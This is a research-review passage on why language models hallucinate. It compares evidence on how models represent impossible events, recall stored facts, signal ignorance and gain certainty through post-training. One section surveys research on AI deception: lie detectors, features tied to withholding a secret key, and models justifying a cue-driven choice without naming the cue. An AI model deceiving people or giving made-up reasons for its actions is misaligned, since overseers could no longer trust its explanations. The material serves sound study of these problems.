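The original view predicts that people who see two wrong birthdays, 3 July and 31 February, will call only the impossible one a hallucination. The confident-falsehood account predicts that they will call both hallucinations once they learn the correct date.

This view also predicts that models and people will differ most over events that people consider impossible. People should judge an impossible event to be very different from a merely unlikely one, while a model that hallucinates should give the two similar probabilities. If models distinguished impossible events from unlikely ones as people do and still invented birthdays and citations, the mismatch couldn't be the cause of those inventions.

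Researchers can test the evidence-relative version by changing only what they tell the model. Once told that someone was born in autumn, a model should move nearly all of its probability away from the other seasons. Any probability that remains there is hallucination on this account, and researchers can measure it without knowing the person's birthday. They can also test for contradictions without an answer key, by checking whether a model's probabilities for "yes" to a question and "yes" to its negation add up to about 1.

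Truncated sampling should reduce absurd answers more than plausible wrong ones, as long as the absurd tokens have low probabilities. It should do little to prevent a wrong date such as 3 July, which is as probable as any other date if the model has no information about the correct one.

The revised view predicts that models and people will reply differently even when they are equally uncertain. Researchers could test this by giving people and a model the same evidence and instructions, then comparing how often each declines to answer. People should decline far more often in a conversation than in a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, while a model with the mismatch would keep naming dates in both.

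## Whether model probabilities follow human judgments of possibility

The human-impossibility account predicts that models, unlike people, will treat unlikely and impossible events much alike. Researchers have tested this with everyday events such as chilling a drink. Some found that string probability follows human judgments quite well, while others found that an impossible sentence often has a higher string probability than a possible one. These results conflict less than they seem to because the researchers used different sentences and measured different things in the models.

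### How people sort events

Hu and colleagues wrote 70 descriptions of ordinary actions. Each description had four endings, one for each modal category: probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable. The impossible endings break physical constraints. The inconceivable ones put an abstract noun where the action needs a physical thing.

Hu and colleagues asked 149 people to sort the descriptions into the four categories, with "nonsense" as the label for the inconceivable ones. Another 50 people rated how likely each event was on a slider scored from 0 to 100.

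| Category | "Chilling a drink using..." | Responses that chose this category | Mean likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

This account relies on people knowing what is impossible, and they mostly agreed on whether an event could happen at all. They accepted the improbable events in 91% of responses and rejected the impossible ones in 87%. Agreement on the exact labels was lower, at 55% for improbable events and 63% for impossible ones, but most of the disagreement was between labels that give the same answer about whether the event could happen. People called an improbable event probable 36% of the time and impossible only 7% of the time. They called an impossible event nonsense 24% of the time and improbable 12% of the time.

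The likelihood ratings fell steeply from improbable to impossible events, but the ratings for impossible and inconceivable events were statistically indistinguishable. People could still easily tell those two categories apart, so Hu and colleagues conclude that people don't sort events simply by how likely they seem.

### String probability for ordinary events

Hu and colleagues then tested five models on the same descriptions, three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3, Meta's family of open models. They measured each ending's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that ending given the start of the sentence. If a model gave "snow" a probability of 1% and "fire" 0.1% (invented numbers), the surprisals would be 4.6 and 6.9. For endings of several tokens, they averaged the surprisal per token so that length alone wouldn't raise it.

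In all five models, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable, impossible and inconceivable endings. Each increase remained clear after Hu and colleagues controlled for how common the endings are in ordinary text. The inconceivable endings were more common, which should have made them less surprising. Hu and colleagues also tested a program that estimates probabilities by counting word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text, and it failed to separate the four categories. The models had evidently learned more than which words tend to occur together.

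This result counts against the simplest form of the human-impossibility account, in which models treat unlikely and impossible events alike. However, human ratings were flat across impossible and inconceivable events, while the models' surprisal kept rising and varied widely among events that people rated near zero. The result is also an average over 70 items, so there could still be many errors on individual items.

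The probability of a string can't exactly match the likelihood of the event it describes, because people write about things that don't happen. Hu and colleagues give the example of an unfinished sentence in which a wizard plucks a scale from "his fire-breathing". The next word is very probably "dragon", even though dragons don't exist.

They also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through ten stages of training. The gap between improbable and impossible events appeared later than the gaps between the other neighbouring categories. This distinction matters most to the human-impossibility account, and it seems to be the hardest of these for a model to learn. Young children likewise tend to call improbable events impossible.

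### When the impossible word fits the topic

Possible events are usually more typical than impossible ones, and the words that describe them fit the topic better. Kauf and colleagues (2023) found that models separate possible from impossible events better than likely from unlikely ones. But the possible events in their main comparison were also typical, so a model could have succeeded by assigning higher probability to typical events.

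James Michaelov and colleagues tried to pull these cues apart in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*. They took sentences from earlier experiments on human reading and varied a single word. "The cure for the disease was discovered by the..." could end in five ways:

- "doctor" is typical
- "patient" is unusual but possible, and fits the topic
- "guest" is unusual but possible, and doesn't fit the topic
- "medication" is impossible but fits the topic
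- "stamp" is impossible and doesn't fit the topic

All the impossible sentences contain an animacy violation, in which a lifeless thing does something only a living being can do. A model gets a pair of sentences right if it gives the possible one a higher string probability, so guessing would score 50%. Each English comparison used 154 pairs, and each Mandarin comparison used 57. Michaelov and colleagues report studying 35 base models, although their English scores cover 40.

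| Possible word / impossible word | Range over 40 models | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor / stamp | 96–100% | 100% | 100% |
| doctor / medication | 86–98% | 98% | 94% |
| patient / stamp | 87–99% | 97% | 97% |
| patient / medication | 69–79% | 79% | 73% |
| guest / stamp | 68–85% | 79% | 75% |
| guest / medication | 17–43% | 31% | 17% |

The fairest tests of possibility compare "patient" with "medication" and "guest" with "stamp". In each pair, both words are unusual, and either both fit the topic or neither does. The models scored between 68% and 85% on these tests, so possibility, or something correlated with it, affects string probability. Fit to the topic has a larger effect. When it favours the possible word, scores rise to 87% or more, and when it favours the impossible word, every model falls below chance. Gemma 2 9B scored 17%, giving the impossible sentence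 a higher probability in 83% of the pairs, so its errors came from a misleading cue rather than from chance.

The Mandarin results were similar, with scores between 22% and 50% on the corresponding comparison. A statistical analysis of the English pairs confirmed that topic fit and typicality each had a separate effect. So did word frequency, which Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge as a possible confound.

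Larger models have the same problem. Michaelov and colleagues tested the Pythia models, a family trained at many sizes. Between the 14-million-parameter version and the 6.9-billion-parameter one, the score for doctor against medication rose from 61% to 93%, but the score for guest against medication went from 30% to 28%. Newer models weren't reliably better either. Google's Gemma 7B scored 41% on the guest comparison, and the later Gemma 2 9B scored 17%.

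Ambiguous wording probably doesn't explain scores as low as 17%. "Discovered by the medication" could begin a sensible sentence about a medication company, so Michaelov and colleagues put a full stop after "medication" to rule out such readings. This helps only partly, because a model computes the probability of "medication" before it reaches the full stop. But the psychologists who wrote the English sentences tried to avoid this kind of ambiguity, and people rated the impossible versions as clearly less plausible.

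*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argues that string probability is similarly unreliable when wording is odd. Its prompts range from grammatical sentences to semantic oddities, such as a "glass of cold laptops", and phrases with scrambled word order.

### A direction for possibility

A model might still represent the difference between possible and impossible events even if its output probabilities don't follow it. Michael Lepori and colleagues looked for such a representation in *Is This Just Fantasy?* They used the state that a model computes for each token, which is a list of up to several thousand numbers. To compare improbable with impossible events, for example, their method works as follows:

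1. Give the model "Someone chilled a drink using snow." and record its state at the full stop, in one chosen layer. Do the same for the sentence ending in "fire".
2. Subtract the fire list from the snow list, number by number.
3. Repeat this for the other pairs and average the differences. The average is the direction, which Lepori and colleagues call a modal difference vector.
4. For a new pair, multiply each sentence's state by the direction, number by number, and add up the results. The sentence with the higher total counts as the improbable one and the other as the impossible one.

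If a state had only two numbers, the snow sentence might have the state (3, 1) and the fire sentence (1, 2), so their difference would be (2, −1). If a second pair had a difference of (2, −3), the average direction would be (2, −2). Two new sentences with states (2, 1) and (1, 3) can then be scored by multiplying each number in the state by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. The totals are 2 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 2 and 1 × 2 − 3 × 2 = −4, so the method labels the first sentence improbable and the second impossible.

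Lepori and colleagues used the 70 items from Hu and colleagues to compute a separate direction for each pair of categories. They chose the layer by repeatedly computing the direction from four fifths of the items and testing it on the rest. Then they applied the directions to sentences from other experiments, some of which broke different rules, including biological impossibilities in one set and animacy violations in two others.

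In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or outperformed string probability in every comparison on these new pairs. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) puts the directions' accuracy at roughly 85% even for the most similar categories, such as improbable and impossible events, where guessing would score 50%. The directions worked less well in smaller models, where string probability was better at separating probable from inconceivable events.

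The directions also predicted where people would disagree. Lepori and colleagues scored each sentence along three of them and fitted a simple statistical model to predict how many people would choose each category. They always tested it on a sentence they had left out of the fit. For Gemma 2 9B, their examples include these:

| "Someone is about to..." | People who called it possible | Predicted from directions | Predicted from string probability |
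|---|---|---|---|
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

These are selected examples, but predictions based on the directions also fitted human answers better overall than predictions based on string probability. Part of the advantage is unsurprising, because a sentence's string probability depends heavily on its length and wording. The directions also gave three numbers per sentence rather than one, but that alone doesn't explain the result, because three randomly chosen directions did worse.

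It is less clear whether models use these directions when they generate text. Lepori and colleagues added a multiple of a direction to the states of two models during generation. Gemma 2 2B normally continued "Someone measured the furniture using a" with "tape measure" or "ruler". With the direction for impossible events added, its continuations included "telescope" and "microscope". The original model also assigned lower probability to the altered text, and the probability fell in the expected order from improbable to inconceivable. But any disturbance that garbles a model's output would lower its probability, and some of the altered continuations were fragments of code or incomplete phrases. Lepori and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary.

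### Why the results differ

The researchers label animacy violations differently. Michaelov and colleagues call them impossible, whereas Lepori and colleagues call them inconceivable. Hu and colleagues didn't test them. On the second labelling, the models that preferred "medication" to "guest" confused improbable events with inconceivable ones. That makes their failure harder to explain, because Lepori and colleagues found that inconceivable events were the first that models learned to separate from the rest. The 85% for improbable and impossible events isn't directly comparable with the 17–43% for guest against medication, since the two figures concern different kinds of sentence.

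String probability did well for Hu and colleagues and badly for Michaelov and colleagues because they tested different sentences. The 70 items about everyday actions don't deliberately pair an impossible word that fits the topic with a possible word that doesn't. When Michaelov and colleagues used pairs without that conflict, string probability usually gave the right answer too.

String probability and the directions still differ when tested on the same sentences. Lepori and colleagues reran the English pairs in which the impossible word fits the topic better, such as "microscope" rather than "traveler" after "The scientific research was funded by the". They report that string probability was "systematically misled" on these pairs, while the directions sorted them reliably. All five of their larger models also appear in the study by Michaelov and colleagues, where they scored between 17%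 and 39% on such pairs. So the same models can contain information that separates the sentences correctly and still give the impossible one a higher probability.

The directions could be detecting something simpler than possibility, but probably not just whether a sentence ends with a person or a thing. That shortcut would be enough to sort these pairs, because "traveler" is a person and "microscope" is a thing. But it would give the wrong answer in another set, where "The teacher bought the laptop" is the possible sentence and "The laptop bought the teacher" is the other one. The directions handled both sets, whereas none of the alternative methods succeeded on more than one. Lepori and colleagues used different directions for different pairs of categories, which still leaves some room for shortcuts.

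Timing may also matter. A model computes the probability of "microscope" before that word is part of the text, but Lepori and colleagues read the model's state at the full stop. Their result shows that a model represents an impossible event as different once the sentence is complete, but not that it had this information when assigning probabilities to the next word.

People's expectations about the next word can also differ from their judgments of whether a sentence describes something possible. Michaelov and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read about someone waiting in a long line at an art museum. Neither "painting" nor "toothbrush" could sensibly replace "line", but people's responses while reading suggested they anticipated "painting" more strongly. A model's string probabilities may therefore resemble human expectations even where they conflict with human judgments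 of possibility.

### What this means for the human-impossibility account

These results suggest that any mismatch is in the model's output probabilities rather than in its internal representations. This is consistent with the probability-mismatch account, which defines hallucination by the probabilities a model assigns. But proponents of the account can no longer assume that models assign probability to impossible things because they fail to distinguish them from possible ones. Models of a few billion parameters do make that distinction internally, at least for short descriptions of everyday events.

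The output mismatch may also have little effect on what a model writes. A model that gives "medication" a higher probability than "guest" may still rarely generate either word. In 86–98% of the pairs, it gives words like "doctor" a higher probability than words like "medication", and truncated sampling may remove both "medication" and "guest". The account concerns the total probability of impossible statements, whereas these experiments compare one impossible sentence with one possible sentence at a time.

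None of the researchers measured hallucination, so they didn't check whether models that sort events poorly invent more birthdays, citations or buttons than models that sort them well. There is also reason to expect only a weak connection, because even perfect judgments of possibility wouldn't supply an unknown birthday. Whether a button is invented depends on what is on a particular page, while these sentences test general knowledge of what people and things can do.

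### Assistants and newer models

Nearly all of these results come from base models released by 2024, and assistants may behave differently. In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, how plausible events were, and did not measure string probability. In one set of sentences, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina is catching a soccer ball on a soccer field. Eight psycholinguistics students rated 120 such sentences. GPT-5.1, set to high reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another.

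The hardest events were just on the implausible side of the boundary, such as the hockey player. The best model was right about only 57% of these, and people also disagreed most about events near the boundary. However, a ballerina can catch a soccer ball, so these judgments are about how plausible an event is, not whether it is possible. The experiment also can't show whether the gap between representation and output persists in these assistants, because their developers don't release the weights that outside researchers would need to compute directions inside them.

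Researchers can examine the internals of open assistants, though, and Lee (2026) did so with Gemma 3 4B IT in *When Language Describes the Impossible*. The test had 85 statements, built from 17 contradictions, paradoxes and philosophical puzzles, each with a coherent counterpart. For example, "A square is drawn inside a circle" was the counterpart to a claim that one figure is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. Lee asked the model to label each statement coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It answered "paradox" for 58 of the 85, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones.

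When Lee scored the model only on whether it separated coherent statements from the rest, it correctly classified 41% of the coherent statements and 93% of the others, an average of 67%. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state just before the model answered averaged 79% on families of statements the classifier hadn't seen. Lepori and colleagues also found better information inside base models than in their output.

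But the comparison favours the classifier, which learned where to draw the line from labelled examples that the model didn't have. Many of the model's errors came from labelling too many statements as paradoxes. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect with statements of fact: classifiers trained on internal states often beat a model's own answers simply because they were better calibrated on uncertain cases. Lee's study is also small, and all of its coherent statements were written as counterparts to the strange ones, so the classifier may have picked up some other difference between the two groups.

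Language models can also judge an argument partly by whether its content is believable, rather than only by whether its conclusion follows. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2026) studied such cases and found that models' internal representations blend validity with plausibility, and that separating the two improved the models' reasoning. A model that can tell that snow, unlike fire, would chill a drink may therefore still have trouble recognising that a believable conclusion contradicts its premises.

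## What a model knows when it gives a wrong answer

Models can represent an event as impossible and still give it a high string probability, and they show a similar gap with facts. If hallucination is a retrieval failure, a model that gives a wrong answer should still contain the right one. If the fact was missing from the training data, as the support account supposes, the model should not contain the right answer at all. The guessing explanation is compatible with both cases, but it fits best if the model has some internal sign that it lacks the answer.

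Researchers don't agree on what it means for a model to know a fact. Some try to read the answer from the model's internal state, some give the model a hint, and others ask it to pick the answer from a list. A model can know a fact according to one of these tests but not another.

### Traces of the right answer

In a study first released in March 2026, Ruscio and Thompson examined how often the right answer is present in a model but too weak at the last step to rank first. They gave eight open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 short questions each. When a model ranked a wrong token first, they counted the right answer's first token as readable if it scored higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question.

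Three decoding methods found the right token in 23–43% of failures, depending on the model and method. One of them, a trained classifier, succeeded in 27–31% of failures. A control version trained on random labels succeeded in 10–15%, about the same as picking one of nine candidates at random. All three methods agreed on only 10–16% of failures. (These figures come from a corrected version of the study, since an error in the original distorted several numbers.) So there is direct evidence of retrieval failure in a minority of these errors. The rest may involve missing facts, or facts stored in a form the methods can't read.

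When the researchers strengthened the right token, it ranked first in 83–92% of failures, and 31–38% of the full answers were then right. A random change of the same size almost never put that token first. But the researchers had to supply the right token in order to strengthen it, so the result doesn't show that the model already had it. Strengthening the token worked somewhat less often on failures with a readable trace than on comparable failures without one.

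A smaller experiment is better evidence of retrieval failure. Ruscio and Thompson looked for questions that a model answered correctly under one prompt format and wrongly under another. They copied the internal state from the successful run into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the layers. The right token then ranked first in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the copied state came from a different question. There were only 18 to 45 such pairs per model, but missing mass can't explain these errors, because the model clearly had the fact and the format determined whether the model answered correctly.

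The study also weakens one explanation of why a model gives a wrong answer when it has stored the right fact, which is that the wrong answer starts with a more common word. Removing the part of the internal state linked to word frequency made the right token the most likely in only 2–5% of failures.

### Hints and multiple choice

In a separate paper also titled *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested recall by giving models the first token of the right answer and letting them finish. They used only answers of at least two tokens. Across 16 open models, this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions. The share was 40–50% in all but the three weakest models, even at 70 billion parameters. A random first token lowered accuracy.

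A hint also supplies information. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics can guess Paris if told it starts with "P". To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired each question with another that had the same kind of answer, and tried the first token of each answer on both questions. They matched the tokens so that the model had given them similar probabilities beforehand. If the hint only supplied information, the model should have been equally confident continuing from either token. The four models they tested were more confident after the right token on 60–67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

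That is evidence of recognition, though not very strong recognition. The models also couldn't make much use of it on their own. When Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and choose by its own confidence, accuracy rose only a little, because the model was usually more confident in its original wrong start. Wrong hints mostly led to wrong answers of the right type, such as another city. The original human-impossibility account leaves out these plausible errors.

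For larger models, the best evidence comes from Calderon and colleagues, who compared recall with recognition on facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text, but 74% when the question was reversed. When the questions were multiple-choice, the reversed ones were no harder than the others for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. Models can sometimes eliminate wrong options without knowing the right one, but it isn't obvious why that would help more with reversed questions.

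Obscurity had a similar effect. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It could directly recall 85% of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63% of the obscure ones. These results count against using missing mass to explain errors about all obscure facts. They don't refute the support account, because these facts were probably in the training data.

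Reasoning before answering also helped models more with facts they had stored than with facts they hadn't. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but failed to recall directly, and only 5–20% of those they hadn't stored. If reasoning only improved guessing, the two rates should have been closer. Inference could explain part of the gap, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to work it out.

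### Answers that a thousand samples miss

Models seem to encode some answers that they almost never produce. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, paired right answers with wrong ones, and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer ranked higher. They then compared rankings based on the model's output probabilities with rankings from a classifier trained on its internal states.

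One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a string probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%. The candidates included two acceptable answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones. Pairing each acceptable answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs, of which string probability ranked three correctly. The classifier ranked all eight correctly and put "Volvo Buses" first, although the model hadn't produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

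On average, the classifier's knowledge score was 40% higher than that of the best method based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The best output-based method was to ask the model whether a given answer was correct and measure the probability of "True". This beat string probability in every comparison, so the models were better at checking answers than at producing them.

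On 56% of questions, every sampled answer was wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the candidates by hand, the classifier ranked it above every wrong candidate on 9% of all questions, even though the model had never generated it.

| Way of choosing an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 21.2% |
| Most common of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
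| Sample with the highest classifier score | 23.7% |
| Highest classifier score, after adding the right answer if no sample matched it | 32.0% |
| Best possible choice from the samples | 44.3% |

The concern that a classifier detects only uncertainty matters less here, because this one ranked answers to the same question, and general uncertainty about the question doesn't favour one answer over another. The result supports the internal version of the retrieval account and shows that a near-zero string probability doesn't mean the model lacks the fact. But on most of the questions where none of the 1,000 samples was correct, the classifier didn't rank the right answer first.

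### Altering the signal for known names

A model that can't answer a question could still represent the fact that it can't. The signal for familiar names is the best-studied example. In 2024 Ferrando and colleagues found directions in the internal states of Gemma models that separate known from unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the assistant decline questions about people it knew. Strengthening the "known" direction made it invent details about names it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Similarly, when Anthropic switched on the "known" signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess.

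Anthropic's researchers also traced an error that the model made without any tampering. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. When the researchers weakened the "known" signal, the model declined to name one. Invented citations of this kind are hard to explain by missing mass.

These experiments show that the signal affects whether a model attempts an answer, but not that it tracks whether the model has the particular fact. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested the difference with 784 questions, some of them about events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B, a small assistant model, answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147, all about events after the cutoff. It declined none of the obscure questions about earlier events and got about two thirds of them wrong.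 For example, when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars (Rod Steiger), it confidently named someone else. The model seems to have declined because of the date in the question rather than any measure of its own ignorance.

Kazei then trained a classifier on the model's internal state just before the first word of the answer. The classifier was 7 percentage points better than the best prediction from the question alone at predicting whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer. The advantage was 16 points for Gemma 2 2B but only 2 points for Llama 3.2 3B, too small to distinguish from noise.

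When Kazei pushed Qwen's internal state towards refusal, its replies began like refusals, but only about a third continued that way, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Forcing the opening words alone produced the same one-third rate. Pushing the internal state the other way turned most refusals into invented answers and left correct answers intact. So Kazei had mostly found a way to control how Qwen's replies begin. This fits the guessing explanation, in which attempting an answer is separate from having one. It also fits the revised human-impossibility view, in which the fault is answering where an informed person would decline.

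The evidence for an internal sign of correctness was mixed. Qwen's internal state improved predictions of whether its answers to these questions were right by at most about 3 points over the question alone. Llama's added 21–25 points on two public question sets, and about 81% of its advantage remained when Kazei applied a classifier trained on one set to another. Llama's developers had trained it to decline questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and the technical reports for Qwen and Gemma describe no such step. This comparison covers only a few small models, but it suggests that training can strengthen a model's internal sign of ignorance. If so, this is evidence against the idea that language models are inherently indifferent to truth.

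Kazei also looked in Qwen for an internal feature specific to invented answers and found none. Invented answers seemed to come from the ordinary process of answering, but without the fact. This favours Karpathy's view that the model does the same thing whether or not people call the result a hallucination.

### Disagreement between samples

Asking a question several times is a cruder way to detect ignorance. Farquhar and colleagues' method, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. It is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all groups, where *p* is each group's share of the answers, and it is zero if every answer means the same thing. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai have a semantic entropy of ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible for three samples.

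Researchers usually evaluate such measures by AUROC, the chance that the measure rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1. In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues reported an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy that treated different wordings as different answers.

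Later work found much of this signal in a single run. Sok and colleagues measured how widely each model spread its probability when choosing the first token of its answer, and got AUROCs between about 0.6 and 0.85 across 16 models. In the model they examined most closely, this measure worked nearly as well as the average over the whole answer. The average probability of the tokens the model produced is less useful. In Kazei's experiment with Qwen, it was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for the rest, with a lot of overlap. Refusals had high probabilities too, because a model can be confident in its wording when it says it doesn't know the answer.

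These results fit both the guessing explanation and the support account, but disagreement among samples doesn't show whether the model contains the right answer. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, choosing the most common answer from 1,000 samples raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, so repeated sampling is much better for detecting doubtful answers than for finding the right ones.

### Wrong with high certainty

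Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't catch errors a model makes consistently. Adi Simhi and other researchers later described a more troubling type of error, in which a model can answer a question correctly but gives a wrong answer with high certainty after a trivial change to the prompt. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) classifies hallucinations by both knowledge and certainty. The guessing explanation and the support account best fit errors made when the model lacks the fact and is unsure. When the model has the fact but is certain of a wrong answer, the retrieval account can explain the missing answer but not the certainty.

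In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured how much probability models give the right answer when they choose a wrong one, by adding up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin an accepted answer. In one example, the model gave the possible beginnings of "Saint Basil's Cathedral" a total of 50%, split among "Saint", "St", "C" and others. It started its answer with "Mos", the most probable single token at 31%. The same splitting made "Canada" beat "the United States" in the invented example. The error is therefore a mismatch between string probability and the model's overall preference rather than a missing fact.

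Yeom and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a "commitment failure" if the model had given the possible beginnings of a right answer a combined probability of at least 20%. The share of wrong answers that were commitment failures rose with model size.

| Assistant model | Wrong answers with at least 20% on a right beginning | Wrong answers that also began with a wrong token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 16% | 2.9% |
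| Qwen2.5-72B | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47% | 10.2% |

The first column of figures overstates how often the models had the answer. In about four fifths of these cases, the model started with an acceptable token and then went wrong, as when it answered "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability it gave "Adam" may have reflected Levine rather than Smith. The last column is the safer measure, and it still shows some errors where the model had the answer, but far fewer.

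Within that smaller group, certainty came mainly from post-training. The probability of the wrong first token rose from 31% in the smallest Qwen assistant to 57% in the largest, and from 33% to 49% in the Llama assistants. In base models it stayed around 30% at every size. In the large assistants, probability was mostly no longer split among wordings, and the wrong answer was more probable than the right one. An answer at 57% is hard to call a blind guess, and training the model to abstain below 50% confidence wouldn't prevent it. The support account doesn't explain the rise, since its theorems concern base models. The confident-falsehood account at least predicts that post-training can make errors more confident, because most tests reward answering.

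### Are deception features active during invention?

Alexander writes in the Astral Codex Ten essay that deception features are active during hallucination. If he is right, something in a model's internal state separates its inventions from sincere mistakes. The text of the essay doesn't name a study for this claim. His earlier essay *The Road To Honest AI* describes work by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's internal state that seemed to represent honesty and used it as a makeshift lie detector. That work may be the background to the claim, but it didn't measure how often deception features accompany invented facts. In one demonstration, the detector also gave a slight dishonesty signal during a mostly honest answer.

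What such a feature means depends on how researchers labelled it. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) used prompts in which a model could reveal or withhold a secret key. It classed 112 features as deception-related because strengthening or reversing them changed what the model did. But a model that invents a birthday, unlike one that withholds a key, may not have the correct information. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) criticises earlier tests of deception for often confusing a lack of knowledge with deception.

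Lie detectors also tend to learn the particular situations in their training data. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, asked models questions neutrally, then applied pressure and looked for answers that contradicted the first ones. Detectors trained on some types of lie reached an AUROC of 0.95 on those types but only 0.70–0.75 on others. About a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 rechecked them, which shows how hard it is to tell a lie from confusion. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that every earlier detector it examined failed at least one of three tests for misleading cues, although a new detector passed all three. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or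 honest.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some apparent lies are really inventions. In one of their set-ups, a star next to a wrong option led models to choose it, and the models then justified the choice without mentioning the star. The process that produced the explanation may have had no access to the cause of the choice, in which case the model was making up a plausible reason rather than concealing the real one.

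Even if a well-tested deception feature were active while a model made up an answer, that would not show that the model knew the right one. The feature might be responding to low confidence, to the falsity of the statement or to its resemblance to fiction. A response to low confidence would support the guessing explanation, but none of the three would show that the model had failed to retrieve an answer it knew. *HalluSAE* (2026) started from hallucinations instead of lies. It used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal state into many separate features, and linked some of them to specific errors, such as replacing one number or name with another.

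## Which remedies reduce hallucination, and what that says about its cause

Each account of hallucination suggests a different remedy, so researchers can also infer the cause from which remedies work. If hallucination is confident falsehood, developers should reward models for admitting ignorance. If it is failed retrieval, they should supply the right document or make stored facts easier to recall. The support account suggests using training data that covers more rare facts. The human-impossibility account suggests removing absurd outputs from the model's distribution, for instance by changing how the sampling program picks tokens.

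### What a hallucination rate measures

Many current figures come from a test called AA-Omniscience, which asks factual questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Models answer without a search tool. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues explain that they designed the test to penalize wrong guesses because most benchmarks reward guessing over abstention. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes two main scores besides plain accuracy. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that declined every question would score zero. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. It follows that

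wrong answers as a share of all questions = share of questions not answered correctly × hallucination rate.

A developer can therefore reduce wrong answers by giving the model more knowledge, which lowers the first factor, or by making it decline more often when it lacks the answer, which lowers the second.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% correct answers and a net score of 67. It must therefore answer about 12% of the questions wrongly and decline or partly answer the other 9%. Although it answers most questions correctly, its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, is about 57% (12 of 21).

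Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so each was wrong on at most 4% of all questions. Fable 5.2, at different settings, has the three highest net scores (67, 65 and 64). Since the Gemini models' net scores are no higher than 64, they answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly. They avoid false answers mainly by declining to answer, while Fable 5.2 does so mainly by answering correctly.

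A tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, has the next-lowest rate, 8%. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B. Models of this size can't store many facts. Suppose one of them answers 5% of the questions correctly (an invented figure) and has a hallucination rate of 8%. It would answer 7.6% of the questions wrongly and decline or partly answer about 87%. More of its full answers would be wrong than right, even though its hallucination rate is one of the lowest on the list.

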